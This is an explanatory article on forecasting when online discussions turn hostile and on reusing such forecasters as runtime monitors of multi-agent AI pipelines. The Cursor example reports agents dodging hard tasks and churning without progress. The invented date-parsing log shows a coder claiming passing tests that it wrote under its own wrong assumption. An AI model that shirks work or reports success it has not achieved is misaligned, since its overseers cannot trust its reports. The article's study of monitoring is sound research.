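# Conversational derailment detection as a runtime monitor for multi-agent AI pipelines

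## What would a derailment monitor watch for in a multi-agent pipeline?

Conversational derailment happens when an initially civil conversation turns into personal attacks. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) introduced the task of predicting, from a discussion's polite opening, whether one participant will later attack another. Researchers have since built forecasters, models that estimate after each message in a Wikipedia or Reddit discussion how likely the discussion is to derail later. These forecasts are meant to let moderators step in before the attacks start.

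In a multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents with separate roles complete a task by exchanging messages, often at length and with no person reading along. Some of these collaborations fail. Because the messages are mostly ordinary language and arrive one at a time, a derailment forecaster could in principle process them too, and raise an alarm early enough to save some of the work. But its designers trained it on conversations in which people lost their tempers, and a pipeline can fail even when every message is civil.

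### Agents, messages and monitors

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) minimally defines an AI agent as a software component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so to run a test, search the web or edit a file, it writes the name of a function and its input values. The surrounding software runs the function, and the result can go into the next prompt.

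An agent's role depends mainly on its prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common roles: a planner breaks the task down, a coder writes and debugs code with a code interpreter, a reviewer assesses quality by reasoning without tools, and an orchestrator coordinates and delegates. When agents pass messages, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. In the orchestrator-worker arrangement that Weber describes, a central agent splits up the task and writes prompts that assign the pieces to workers. In a planner-executor system, the workers also send feedback, and the planner revises its plan and delegates again.

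Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system at the software company Cursor in which planner agents explored a codebase and created tasks, hundreds of workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In close to a week, the system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, faster than anyone could read along.

A runtime monitor reads a system's activity while it runs and can raise an alarm before the run ends. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares it to a cockpit alarm. Weber treats supervising agents as an add-on, like logging in conventional software, because they take no part in solving the task and a developer can attach them to any architecture without altering it.

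*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a trajectory, a sequence of turns $t_0, t_1, \dots$, each recording which role acted, what it did and what content resulted. After each turn $t_k$, the monitor sees only the prefix $t_0, \dots, t_k$ and must return either continue or alarm.

Most work on agent failure explains runs after they end, which is easier than detecting failures as they happen. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 methods for diagnosing failures and found none that works during a run, though four of the nine anomaly detectors they surveyed do. They also found that logs capture individual model and tool calls well but exchanges between agents less consistently. This is a problem for a derailment monitor, which would rely on those exchanges.

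### Forecasting is different from toxicity detection

A toxicity classifier labels messages as abusive or not after they have been posted, so even a perfect one is too late to prevent an attack. A forecaster estimates the chance of an attack before anyone writes it. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) points out that this gives a moderator time to intervene.

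*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives the example of two Wikipedia editors arguing over whether a Belgian political crisis began in 2007 or 2010. One editor keeps asking for a source, and the other keeps brushing the request aside. No single comment is outright offensive, but a human reader senses tension in the sequence, and the conversation ends in a personal attack. A classifier that scores comments one by one would find little, because the signal is in how each comment answers, or fails to answer, the one before.

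Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write the forecaster's output after message $t$ as

$$\hat{y}_t = P(\text{event} \mid \text{conversation up to } t).$$

The monitor decides separately whether to raise an alarm, usually by checking whether the estimate $\hat{y}_t$ exceeds a fixed threshold $T$. Under the usual scoring convention, a single crossing counts as a prediction that the conversation will derail, even if the estimate later falls back below $T$.

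Every conversation therefore falls into one of four categories. The table below shows how many of 1,000 conversations would fall into each. It uses rounded error rates that Tran and colleagues measured on Reddit discussions for Gemma2 9B, the most accurate of the 13 models they compared. Half the conversations in their test data derail. The right-hand column applies the same rates to a hypothetical forum where only one in twenty does.

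| Outcome | Half derail | One in twenty derails |
|---|---|---|
| Derails, alarm beforehand | 380 | 38 |
| Derails, no alarm | 120 | 12 |
| Stays civil, alarm | 170 | 323 |
| Stays civil, no alarm | 330 | 627 |

Recall is the share of derailing conversations that set off an alarm before they derail, here 380 of 500, or 76%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy conversations that set off an alarm, here 170 of 500, or 34%. Both rates are the same in each column because the forecaster is the same. Precision, the share of alarms followed by a real derailment, differs because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that derail where the monitor runs. Precision is 380 of 550, or 69%, in the balanced data, but only 38 of 361 on the hypothetical forum, where derailment is rarer, so roughly nine alarms in ten there are false. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge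 this problem in their own work, which also used balanced data, and suggest a stricter threshold for real use.

The remaining measure is the horizon, the number of messages between a correct alarm and the derailment it predicted. The model tested on Wikipedia conversations gave an average of three comments' notice, which in over half of the conversations meant at least three hours. Agents can reply within seconds, so three messages' notice in a pipeline may leave a human supervisor no time to act, although software could still react.

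### Hostility and stalling

A monitor for agents would watch for two outcomes. The first is a collaboration turning adversarial, which happens when one agent starts working against another instead of on the task. It might insult or accuse the other agent, or undo or block its work. Disagreement alone is not enough, because some agents are supposed to find fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, includes a critic among its standard roles, with "adversarial evaluation" as its main capability.

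A collaboration stops making progress when the messages keep coming but nothing in them, no new fact or decision or change to the work, brings the task closer to completion. Lin saw this in an earlier version of the Cursor system, where agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work churned for long periods without getting anywhere. Calling this derailment stretches the word beyond its meaning in the human research. (There is a further sense to keep apart. In MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures, "task derailment" means drifting off to irrelevant topics, as *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines it.)

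Stalling is harder to identify than hostility because healthy work can look similar. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found unnecessary repetition of steps in more than half of the successful runs of one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and in more than half of its failed runs. A collaboration can also recover from a bad review. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a reviewer whose suggested correction introduced a new error into a coder's program, which the loop of running, reviewing and fixing handled.

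Derailment research has studied hostility almost exclusively. The labels in the three datasets that Yuan and colleagues use cover only hostile behavior. Crowdworkers marked 4,188 Wikipedia conversations for personal attacks. For 19,578 Reddit conversations, the label records whether a moderator removed a comment for rudeness or hostility. The GitHub set is closest to what agents do, since its participants discuss software problems to solve them, but it also separates toxic threads (202) from civil ones (696), so a civil thread in which the bug never got fixed would count as healthy. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) cites the shortage of derailment datasets as the reason its experiments used only Wikipedia and Reddit.

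However, the event in the formula above does not have to be an attack. Tran and colleagues list related work that forecasts whether an attempt at persuasion will succeed or what a team will decide. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil expected that extensions of their model might focus on other dynamics, such as "stonewalling".

### A polite failure

In the invented log below, a planner, a coder and a reviewer are working on a small program that has to read dates from a supplier's file.

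| No. | From | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Please write a function that reads the order dates in the supplier's file and returns them as year-month-day. Sample row: order 1182, 25/03/2026, 40 units. The reviewer will check the result. |
| 2 | Coder | Done. The function reads month/day/year and skips any row it cannot parse. All 12 tests pass. Should it keep a list of the skipped rows? |
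| 3 | Reviewer | Thank you for this. The dates are not handled correctly yet. Please revise and resubmit. |
| 4 | Coder | Happy to. Which dates come out wrong? Could you send me one row that fails? |
| 5 | Reviewer | The date handling is not correct yet. Please revise it and resubmit. |
| 6 | Coder | Revised. The function now accepts two-digit years. All 14 tests pass. |
| 7 | Reviewer | Thank you. The dates are still not handled correctly. Please revise and resubmit. |
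| 8 | Coder | Revised. The function now accepts dashes as well as slashes. All 17 tests pass. |
| 9 | Planner | Thanks, both. Please carry on until the reviewer approves. |
| 10 | Reviewer | Thank you. The date handling is still not correct. Please revise and resubmit. |

The reviewer is right every time. The sample date starts with 25, which can't be a month, so the supplier must write the day first. The coder's function reads the month first, so it drops the sample row and silently turns 4 March into 3 April. The tests pass because the coder wrote them with the same mistaken assumption. But the reviewer never names a failing date, and after message 4 the coder stops asking for one and starts guessing.

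Everything needed to end the loop has been in the log since message 1, which is realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that most of the trajectories already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, something detected the fault, as the reviewer does here, but detection never led to a fix.

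A toxicity classifier would pass all ten messages, and a forecaster trained on human quarrels might do no better, because the messages are so courteous. As in the Belgian dispute, someone asks a reasonable question and is brushed off. Between people, this tends to build tension, but here the coder just stops asking questions. A monitor that looks for friction could even score the change as an improvement, since the coder also reports more passing tests each round.

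It is also unclear at which message this collaboration derails, so the horizon has no clear end point. Zhang and colleagues use the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. In this log, that is most naturally message 2, where the coder reads the month first. Someone following only the conversation would more likely choose message 5, when the question goes unanswered, or message 7, when the same rejection appears for the third time. An alarm after message 5 would be three messages late if the derailment is at message 2, but two messages early if it is at message 7. It might also be a false alarm, since the reviewer could still have produced the failing row in message 7. Researchers studying personal attacks mostly avoid this problem because an attack happens in a particular comment.

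### Which parts could carry over

The central question is which parts of the research on human conversations could serve a monitor for agents: its data, the cues it has identified, its trained models, its alarm rules or its interventions. Some could be useful even if others are not.

The data look least likely to help catch stalls, since the main datasets label only hostility. Some cues could still be useful, because unanswered questions and repeated dismissals may well mark a failing collaboration among agents. But a model may have to relearn what those cues predict, since between agents they may lead to another round of guessing rather than an insult. A forecaster trained on those datasets has learned to treat the cues as signs of coming hostility, so it could fail on the log above even if a new model using some of the same cues would succeed.

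Alarm rules depend less on the setting they were developed for. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) separates estimating risk from deciding whether to alert anyone, so a rule for that decision could work with estimates from a quite different model. The rule would still need a new threshold wherever the base rate of derailment or the consequences of a false alarm differ.

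Interventions raise a different problem, because those made for human conversations are designed to influence people. ConvoWizard, a tool that Tran and colleagues describe, shows participants in an online discussion how likely it is to derail and whether their draft reply would make matters worse, in the hope that they will reconsider before posting. An operator has blunter options with agents and can stop a run, restart it or insert a message. A message warning of rising tension would not help the coder in the log, but one that referred it back to the sample row could let it finish the job.

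## How do models forecast that a human discussion will turn hostile?

The earliest forecaster used only a discussion's first comment and first reply. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, researchers at Cornell University, Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation tested whether these two messages already contain signs of a later attack. They used Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. Talk pages are closer to an agent pipeline than most online forums are, because people there have work to finish together.

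For example, two discussions about the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine Soviet hikers died in 1959, began without open rudeness, but the first ended in insults. It began with an editor asking why the article left out a theory about a foreign intelligence group. The reply was another question, roughly whether a bad source belongs in the article just because it exists. In the second discussion, an editor asked whether a newspaper was reliable, softened the point with phrases like "it seems", and got a direct answer.

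### Matching quarrels with civil conversations

Examples like these are hard to collect because only about one in a hundred Wikipedia comments is antisocial. The team reconstructed about 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's edit history, ran a toxicity classifier over the comments, and kept conversations that scored low at the start and high later. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who opened the discussion. Three crowdworkers read each candidate, and the team kept only the 14% that all three judged to end in a personal attack. Other crowdworkers checked that the earlier comments were civil.

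Discussions about politics or religion turn hostile more often, so a model could score well just by recognizing the topic. To prevent this, the researchers matched each derailing conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible. This left 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each.

Because of this matching, exactly half the conversations derail. The selection favors blatant attacks because crowdworkers never read subtle ones that the classifier scored low.

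### What the opening exchange gives away

The team used grammatical patterns to find politeness strategies in the first two comments of each conversation. They also grouped comments by the kind of reply they tend to draw, which produced six types of opening move, such as disputing a fact or proposing to coordinate work. They then compared how often each cue appeared in derailing and civil conversations.

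| Cue | Where it appears | More common before |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question ("Why's there no mention of it?") | First comment | An attack |
| Sentence that starts with "you" | First comment | An attack |
| Dispute over a fact in the article | First comment | An attack |
| "You" anywhere in the text | First reply | An attack |
| Greeting or thanks | First comment | A civil ending |
| Hedge ("I don't think...") | First comment | A civil ending |
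| Request or offer to coordinate work | First comment | A civil ending |
| Sentence that starts with "I" or "we" | First reply | A civil ending |

The future attacker's conversation partner also produces these cues. When the attacker opened the discussion, the partner's reply contained more direct language than usual, perhaps because the partner was pushing back.

To test how well the cues predict derailment, the researchers gave a simple statistical model both conversations in a pair and had it pick the one that would derail. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 56.7% for a model that used only word counts. Adding the toxicity classifier's scores raised accuracy to 64.9%. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time when three of them voted on each of 100 pairs.

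When the attack came after the fourth comment, a model using these cues still picked out the conversation that turned hostile in 67.4% of pairs, while a model using word counts did no better than chance. But these are correlations, so it is unclear whether rephrasing a blunt question would have prevented an attack, or whether blunt questions simply come from people who were already annoyed.

In the date-parsing log above, the reviewer thanks the coder in three of its four messages. In discussions between Wikipedia editors, thanking is a sign that the conversation is less likely to turn hostile.

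### Labels from moderators

Crowdsourced labels are expensive, so Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil added a dataset that needs no annotators. It comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They treated each comment that moderators had removed for rudeness as a derailment, and paired its conversation with a civil one under the same original post. This gave them 6,842 conversations. They also enlarged the Wikipedia set to 4,188 conversations, focusing on longer discussions because the original ones were mostly short.

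Tran and colleagues later extended the Reddit collection to 2022, nearly tripling its size. They also dropped conversations with comments deleted for other reasons, because the remaining text no longer matched what participants had replied to.

The Reddit labels record what working moderators actually did, but they are noisier because moderators miss some rude comments and nobody checked that the comments before a removal were civil. A model that does well on this data may therefore sometimes be detecting rudeness that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting it.

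### CRAFT makes a forecast after every comment

A model that read only the opening exchange would have missed most of the Belgian dispute, because the tension came from repeated questions and dismissals later on. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT (Conversational Recurrent Architecture for Forecasting) to update its estimate of whether a discussion will turn hostile as each comment arrives. They based the design on chatbots, which also have to track a conversation as it grows.

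CRAFT uses recurrent neural networks. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every step. The first network, the utterance encoder, goes through a comment word by word. After word $w_m$ its hidden state is

$$h^{\text{enc}}_m = f_{\text{enc}}(h^{\text{enc}}_{m-1}, w_m),$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is a function whose details the network learns. The state after the last word represents the whole comment.

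A conversation encoder then does the same thing one level up, with comments in place of words. If comment $n$ has $M_n$ words, the state after that comment is

$$h^{\text{con}}_n = f_{\text{con}}(h^{\text{con}}_{n-1}, h^{\text{enc}}_{M_n}).$$

This state depends on every comment so far and on their order.

Training these networks from scratch takes far more data than a few thousand labeled conversations. The researchers therefore started with a task that needs no labels, generating the next comment in a conversation. They added a third network, a decoder, and trained the whole system to generate that comment from $h^{\text{con}}_n$. They had a million unlabeled Wikipedia conversations and more than 600,000 from Reddit for this training. To generate the next comment well, the system needs encoders that represent something about where the conversation is heading.

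They then replaced the decoder with a prediction head, a small network that turns $h^{\text{con}}_n$ into a forecast between 0 and 1. Training on the labeled conversations adjusted the head and the encoders together, so the encoders became more specialized in derailment. In use, each new comment passes through both encoders and the head, which outputs a new forecast.

Without pre-training, CRAFT performed no better than random guessing. The full model reached 66.5% accuracy on Wikipedia and 63.4% on Reddit. Disabling the conversation encoder, so that each forecast depended only on the latest comment, reduced accuracy to 64.9% on Wikipedia and 57.7% on Reddit.

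They also tested whether the order of comments matters. For each alarm, they shuffled the comments before the one that triggered it and ran CRAFT again. About 20% of the alarms on Wikipedia and 12% on Reddit disappeared. So the model uses order, but most alarms did not depend on it.

### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a probability

Newer forecasters start from language models already trained on huge amounts of text. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned several of these models by continuing their training on derailment data. They prompt the model to act as a moderator, give it the conversation so far, and ask whether the conversation will turn into a personal attack now or at any later point. The model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

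A language model chooses its next word by computing a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The forecaster ignores all of them except the logits for the two permitted answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a probability:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

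The forecast depends only on the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. Equal logits give a forecast of 0.5. If "Yes" leads by 0.5, the forecast is 0.62, and if it leads by 1, the forecast is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.65, only the larger lead would set off an alarm, although the model would most likely write "Yes" in both cases. Using the logits instead of the written answer therefore lets an operator choose how cautious the monitor should be.

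Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its logits fit the labeled conversations. This takes fairly little compute, since training the larger models on the main Reddit dataset took about ten hours with workstation graphics hardware.

### Why these models react to immediate tension

Each training conversation has a single label, which records how it ended, and the individual comments are unlabeled. Models are therefore usually trained on one snapshot per conversation, which contains every comment except the last. In a conversation that derails, the omitted comment is the attack.

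The positive training examples all stop one message short of an attack, but in use the model has to make a forecast after every comment. Kim and colleagues argue that this mismatch biases forecasters towards immediate tension. The model learns what a conversation looks like just before an attack, and much less about how trouble develops over several messages.

The civil examples add to the problem. Suppose two people argue fiercely, then one apologizes and they part on good terms. The training snapshot includes the apology, so the model learns that a conversation with an apology near the end stays civil. It is never trained on the heated middle alone, labeled as civil. In use, the model has to forecast the outcome of a similar argument before anyone has apologized, when the conversation looks much like one that is about to derail. Tran and colleagues call such points "hard moments".

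They found some indirect evidence in the thresholds that the models overestimate the risk in tense moments. They had tuned the threshold $T$ on separate data for each of five training runs of the six best models. The best value was above 0.5 in 28 of the 30 runs and averaged 0.65. Without tuning, the accuracy of Google's Gemma2 9B drops from 71.0% to 67.4%. However, a high threshold would help even a model without this bias, because a single crossing counts as an alarm and every additional comment is another opportunity for a false one.

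One remedy is to also train on partial conversations, labeling each with the eventual outcome, but Kim and colleagues report that earlier comparisons found this works less well than using the snapshots. This may be because many early comments contain no hint of the outcome, so their labels are mostly noise.

### Thirteen models on the same test

Until 2025 it was hard to tell how much newer models had improved on CRAFT, because research groups tested them in different ways. Some assumed the forecaster knows the conversation's length in advance, and few mentioned tuning the threshold. Reported results differed even for the same model. Tran and colleagues therefore tested 13 models with the same procedure, averaging each model's results over five training runs. The table shows the results for eight of them on the enlarged Reddit set.

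| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
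| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

CRAFT has the best recall and the longest horizon in the table, but only because it raises alarms in more than half of the civil conversations. A monitor that raised an alarm after the first message of every conversation would have perfect recall and the longest possible horizon, but it would be useless. Comparing horizons is therefore useful only between models with similar false positive rates.

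Most of the improvement since CRAFT is in the false positive rate, which fell by about 21 percentage points between CRAFT and Gemma2. Much of that came with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model. Gemma2 is many times larger than RoBERTa-large but only 2.4 points more accurate. On Wikipedia, the best result is slightly lower, with Gemma2 at 69.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 36.9%.

Work from 2026 has not raised the top accuracy. In May, Kim and colleagues still treated Gemma2 9B as the best model. Yuan and colleagues improved forecasts where training data are scarce, but with the full Reddit training set, an ordinary RoBERTa-large did slightly better than their method. All 13 benchmark models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, so fine-tuning a much larger one might raise accuracy.

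### Can a forecast recover from a false alarm?

The usual scoring rule does not reward a model for lowering its forecast after the participants make up. Yet a tool like ConvoWizard would be of little use if the risk it displays stayed high after people had calmed down.

Tran and colleagues proposed a measure called forecast recovery. A recovery occurs when a forecast crosses the threshold at some point but is back below it at the last forecast before the conversation's final comment. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails after all. With $CR$ correct and $IR$ incorrect recoveries in a test set of $N$ conversations,

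$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{CR}{N} - \frac{IR}{N}.$$

This difference, recovery, equals the accuracy of the last forecast minus the accuracy under the usual rule. A correct recovery counts as an error under the usual rule, because the model did raise an alarm, but it would count as a success if only the last forecast mattered. The reverse is true of an incorrect recovery. Gemma2's recovery is +1.8 points, so its last forecasts are right 72.8% of the time. CRAFT's is +4.9 points, which raises its accuracy from 62.8% under the usual rule to 67.7% for the last forecast.

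CRAFT's score is the highest of the 13 models, even though CRAFT is the least accurate. Converting the published rates into counts per 1,000 conversations shows why.

| Model | False alarms | Later withdrawn | Correct alarms | Later withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 278 | 120 (43%) | 406 | 71 (18%) |
| Mistral 7B | 173 | 81 (47%) | 380 | 52 (14%) |
| Gemma2 9B | 171 | 84 (49%) | 380 | 66 (17%) |

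CRAFT scores higher than the other two models because it has many more false alarms to withdraw, even though it withdraws a smaller share of them. Mistral's lead over Gemma2 is more meaningful, since the two raise almost the same number of alarms and Mistral withdraws fewer of the correct ones.

Recovery is most useful for showing how much context matters. When Tran and colleagues reran Gemma2 with only the latest comment as input, its accuracy dropped by 2.3 points, to 68.7%. DeBERTaV3-large lost one point. Recovery fell much more, from +1.8 to −4.7 for Gemma2 and from +1.1 to −3.5 for DeBERTaV3-large, which means that without the earlier comments, both models dropped more correct alarms than false ones.

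The small loss of accuracy suggests that much of these models' success comes from recognizing tense messages, and that the course of the conversation adds relatively little. That is bad news for anyone hoping to reuse them on agents. In the date-parsing log, each of the reviewer's repeated rejections is ordinary feedback on its own and is a problem only because of what came before it.

Recovery is also a limited guide for a live monitor. It depends only on the final forecast, so it doesn't capture repeated rises and falls. Half of Gemma2's false alarms may go away by themselves, but a moderator may already have stepped in by then. Preventing these unnecessary interventions requires holding some alarms back.

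### Summarizing how people interact

The other approaches change the forecaster's input. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) tests summaries that leave out most of the content of a discussion and describe the interaction instead, including tone, changes in tone and the tactics people use. In one human-written example, a speaker in a discussion about capitalism rudely dismisses an answer, gets a sarcastic reply, then receives a sincere apology and calms down. The ordinary summary of the same discussion covers profit, ethics and economic collapse, without indicating that anyone was angry.

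For the forecasting test, the researchers removed the last three comments of each conversation and any attack. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, summarize what remained and then, given a few labeled examples, predict whether the conversation derailed. On 100 test conversations, half of which derailed, its predictions were correct 67.3% of the time with the interaction summaries, 58.3% with ordinary summaries and 60.0% with the transcripts themselves.

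That is a notable gain from discarding information. The 67.3% isn't comparable with the benchmark's 71.0%, though, because the tests differ too much. These forecasts were all made three comments before the end, the conversations were longer than usual, and the test set was small. A live version would have to write a new summary as each message arrived, which the researchers did not try.

The summaries may be more useful to human supervisors. Hua and colleagues asked 20 students to predict the outcomes of 20 conversations. With transcripts, the students took 132 seconds per conversation and were right 60% of the time. With machine-written summaries they took 45 seconds and were right 59% of the time, and with human-written ones they took 31 seconds and were right 62% of the time. For someone checking an alarm in a long agent log, cutting the reading time by two thirds could matter more than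 a few points of accuracy. However, only half of the machine-written summaries mentioned a change in tone, compared with three quarters of the human-written ones.

### Simulating what comes next

In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan have a language model write several possible continuations of a conversation and use them to predict how it will end. If most of the continuations turn hostile, the real conversation probably will too. On the Wikipedia data, this approach improved accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points over the best earlier method and over GPT-4o prompted with a few examples. On a second set of Reddit discussions, the gain was 18 to 20 points.

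However, the method makes its one prediction immediately before the final comment, which is easier than monitoring a live conversation. The forecaster doesn't have to determine when to raise an alarm, and it can't raise a false one during an argument that later calms down. The method also requires knowing that the next comment is the last, and that information isn't available in a live conversation. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) likewise gave their model every comment in a GitHub thread up to the first toxic one.

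Kim and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the full task, with a forecast after every comment. They generated possible next replies, had the fine-tuned Gemma2 model estimate the risk after each one, and combined the estimates. Averaging them gave 70.2% accuracy and a majority vote gave 70.0%, slightly below the model's 70.9% without simulation. False alarms also rose a little. The large gains did not carry over to live forecasting. Longer simulations could still help, since these covered only the next reply. Simulated replies were useful for deciding when to delay an alarm.

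### Prompting a model without training it

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labeled conversations, which most settings don't have. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could forecast derailment from instructions alone, or with some examples in the prompt. They ran four commercial models on the Wikipedia data and on the original 6,842 Reddit conversations. The table shows the Reddit results next to those that Tran and colleagues obtained for a fine-tuned Gemma2 on the same collection. The false positive rates for the four prompted models are calculated from their published recall and precision, given that half the conversations derail.

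| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.7% | 88.7% | 61% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 56.4% | 94.2% | 81% | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.7% | 89.3% | 60% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted | 61.7% | 85.8% | 62% | 4.6 |
| Gemma2 9B, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 76.8% | 33% | 4.0 |

Olpadkar and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance and earlier warnings than existing methods. The warnings do come earlier, but at least 60% of the civil Reddit conversations trigger false alarms. The performance claim is based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ignores civil conversations that the model correctly leaves unflagged. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Reddit was 68.4%, while a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 66.7% on balanced data. The comparison also left out the fine-tuned language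 models that did best in the benchmark.

GPT-4o did better on Wikipedia, with 68.3% accuracy, close to the fine-tuned Gemma2's 69.2%. But it needed 200 example conversations in the prompt, which makes every forecast more expensive, and it still raised false alarms in about half of the civil conversations. The University of Tsukuba reports that in a similar comparison by its researchers, models not trained for the task matched and sometimes beat one that was. The four commercial models that Olpadkar and colleagues tested date from 2024, and today's much stronger models may well make fewer errors.

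The prompted models often wrongly flagged passionate but civil debates. They also missed what Olpadkar and colleagues call "slow-burn" derailments, which start politely and gradually turn hostile. They were most reliable when a conversation already contained open incivility or explicit talk of enforcing the rules.

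## When should a forecaster raise an alarm, and when should it wait?

A conversation can derail or end at any comment, and a forecaster cannot know in advance which one. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call this the unknown horizon. After every comment, the forecaster must either raise an alarm on the evidence so far or wait for another comment, which might clear up a misunderstanding, be the attack itself, or never come.

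Many earlier systems avoided deciding when to raise an alarm by requiring the attack's position to be known in advance or by reading a fixed number of opening comments. Reading a fixed number misses trouble that develops later if the number is small, and may delay the forecast until after the attack if it is large.

Research on early classification of time series, which tries to identify a series of measurements before it is complete, treats waiting as a cost. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) counts both the cost of a wrong prediction, $C_m$, and the cost of delay, $C_d$, which usually grows over time. Predicting $\hat{y}$ at time $t$ when the truth is $y$ then costs

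$$C_m(\hat{y} \mid y) + C_d(t).$$

In that problem the series has a known length, which sets a deadline for answering, while a discussion has no deadline. Agent pipelines fall in between, because an operator can cap the number of steps, but a run may fail or finish long before the cap.

### One threshold, checked after every message

Written as a formula, the usual fixed-threshold rule after message $u_k$ is

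$$g_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{derailment} \mid u_1, \dots, u_k) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $g_k = 1$ means raising an alarm and $g_k = 0$ means waiting for the next message. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey, calls such rules confidence-based. They don't explicitly weigh the cost of an error against the cost of delay, and this one uses only the latest score. Other rules in the survey also anticipate how the series might continue.

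The chance of a false alarm grows with each check. If a forecaster checked after every message, and each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-message conversation would have about a 40% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Real checks are not independent, because they share earlier messages, but longer conversations still carry more risk.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) bases its alarm threshold on the highest score that each successful agent run reaches at any step. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those maximums, say 5%, exceeds it, with a safety margin for small samples. A run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so this caps the false positive rate per run, however long the runs are.

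But a stricter threshold also misses more real derailments. Kim and colleagues argue that the threshold rule has a deeper flaw, because it treats a tense moment as if the rest of the conversation were already fixed. So an argument about to cool down gets the same alarm as one about to escalate.

### What human forecasters do differently

Kim and colleagues used a game to study how people choose between raising an alarm and waiting. Nine university students read Reddit conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, they either revealed the next one or guessed that the conversation would go awry. To win, they had to reveal every comment in a civil conversation, or guess before the attack appeared in one that derailed. They learned the right answer after each conversation and compared scores after each round.

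After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations. Both rounds drew on the same 84 conversations, half of which derailed, but no volunteer saw the same conversation twice. The volunteers raised false alarms in 24.4% of the civil conversations in the first round and 15.6% in the second, compared with 36.2% for the fine-tuned Gemma2 model on the same conversations.

They also missed more derailments than the model did, with recall of 48.9% in the first round and 55.6% in the second. Half the conversations derailed, so their second-round rates give an accuracy of 70%, about the same as the model's.

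The 15.6% comes from seven false alarms in only 45 games with civil conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. Even the top of that range is below the model's rate.

The volunteers raised alarms at moments that the model scored as less tense. Its risk estimate averaged 0.61 when they raised an alarm, compared with 0.72 when the model raised one. This counts against the explanation that people simply demand stronger evidence.

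What differed was what happened next. Kim and colleagues measured the drop in estimated risk after message $k$ as

$$D_k = P(\text{derailment} \mid u_1, \dots, u_k) - P(\text{derailment} \mid u_1, \dots, u_{k+1}),$$

which is positive if tension falls. It fell after 61% of the model's alarms but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back selectively, when they sense that an argument is about to calm down.

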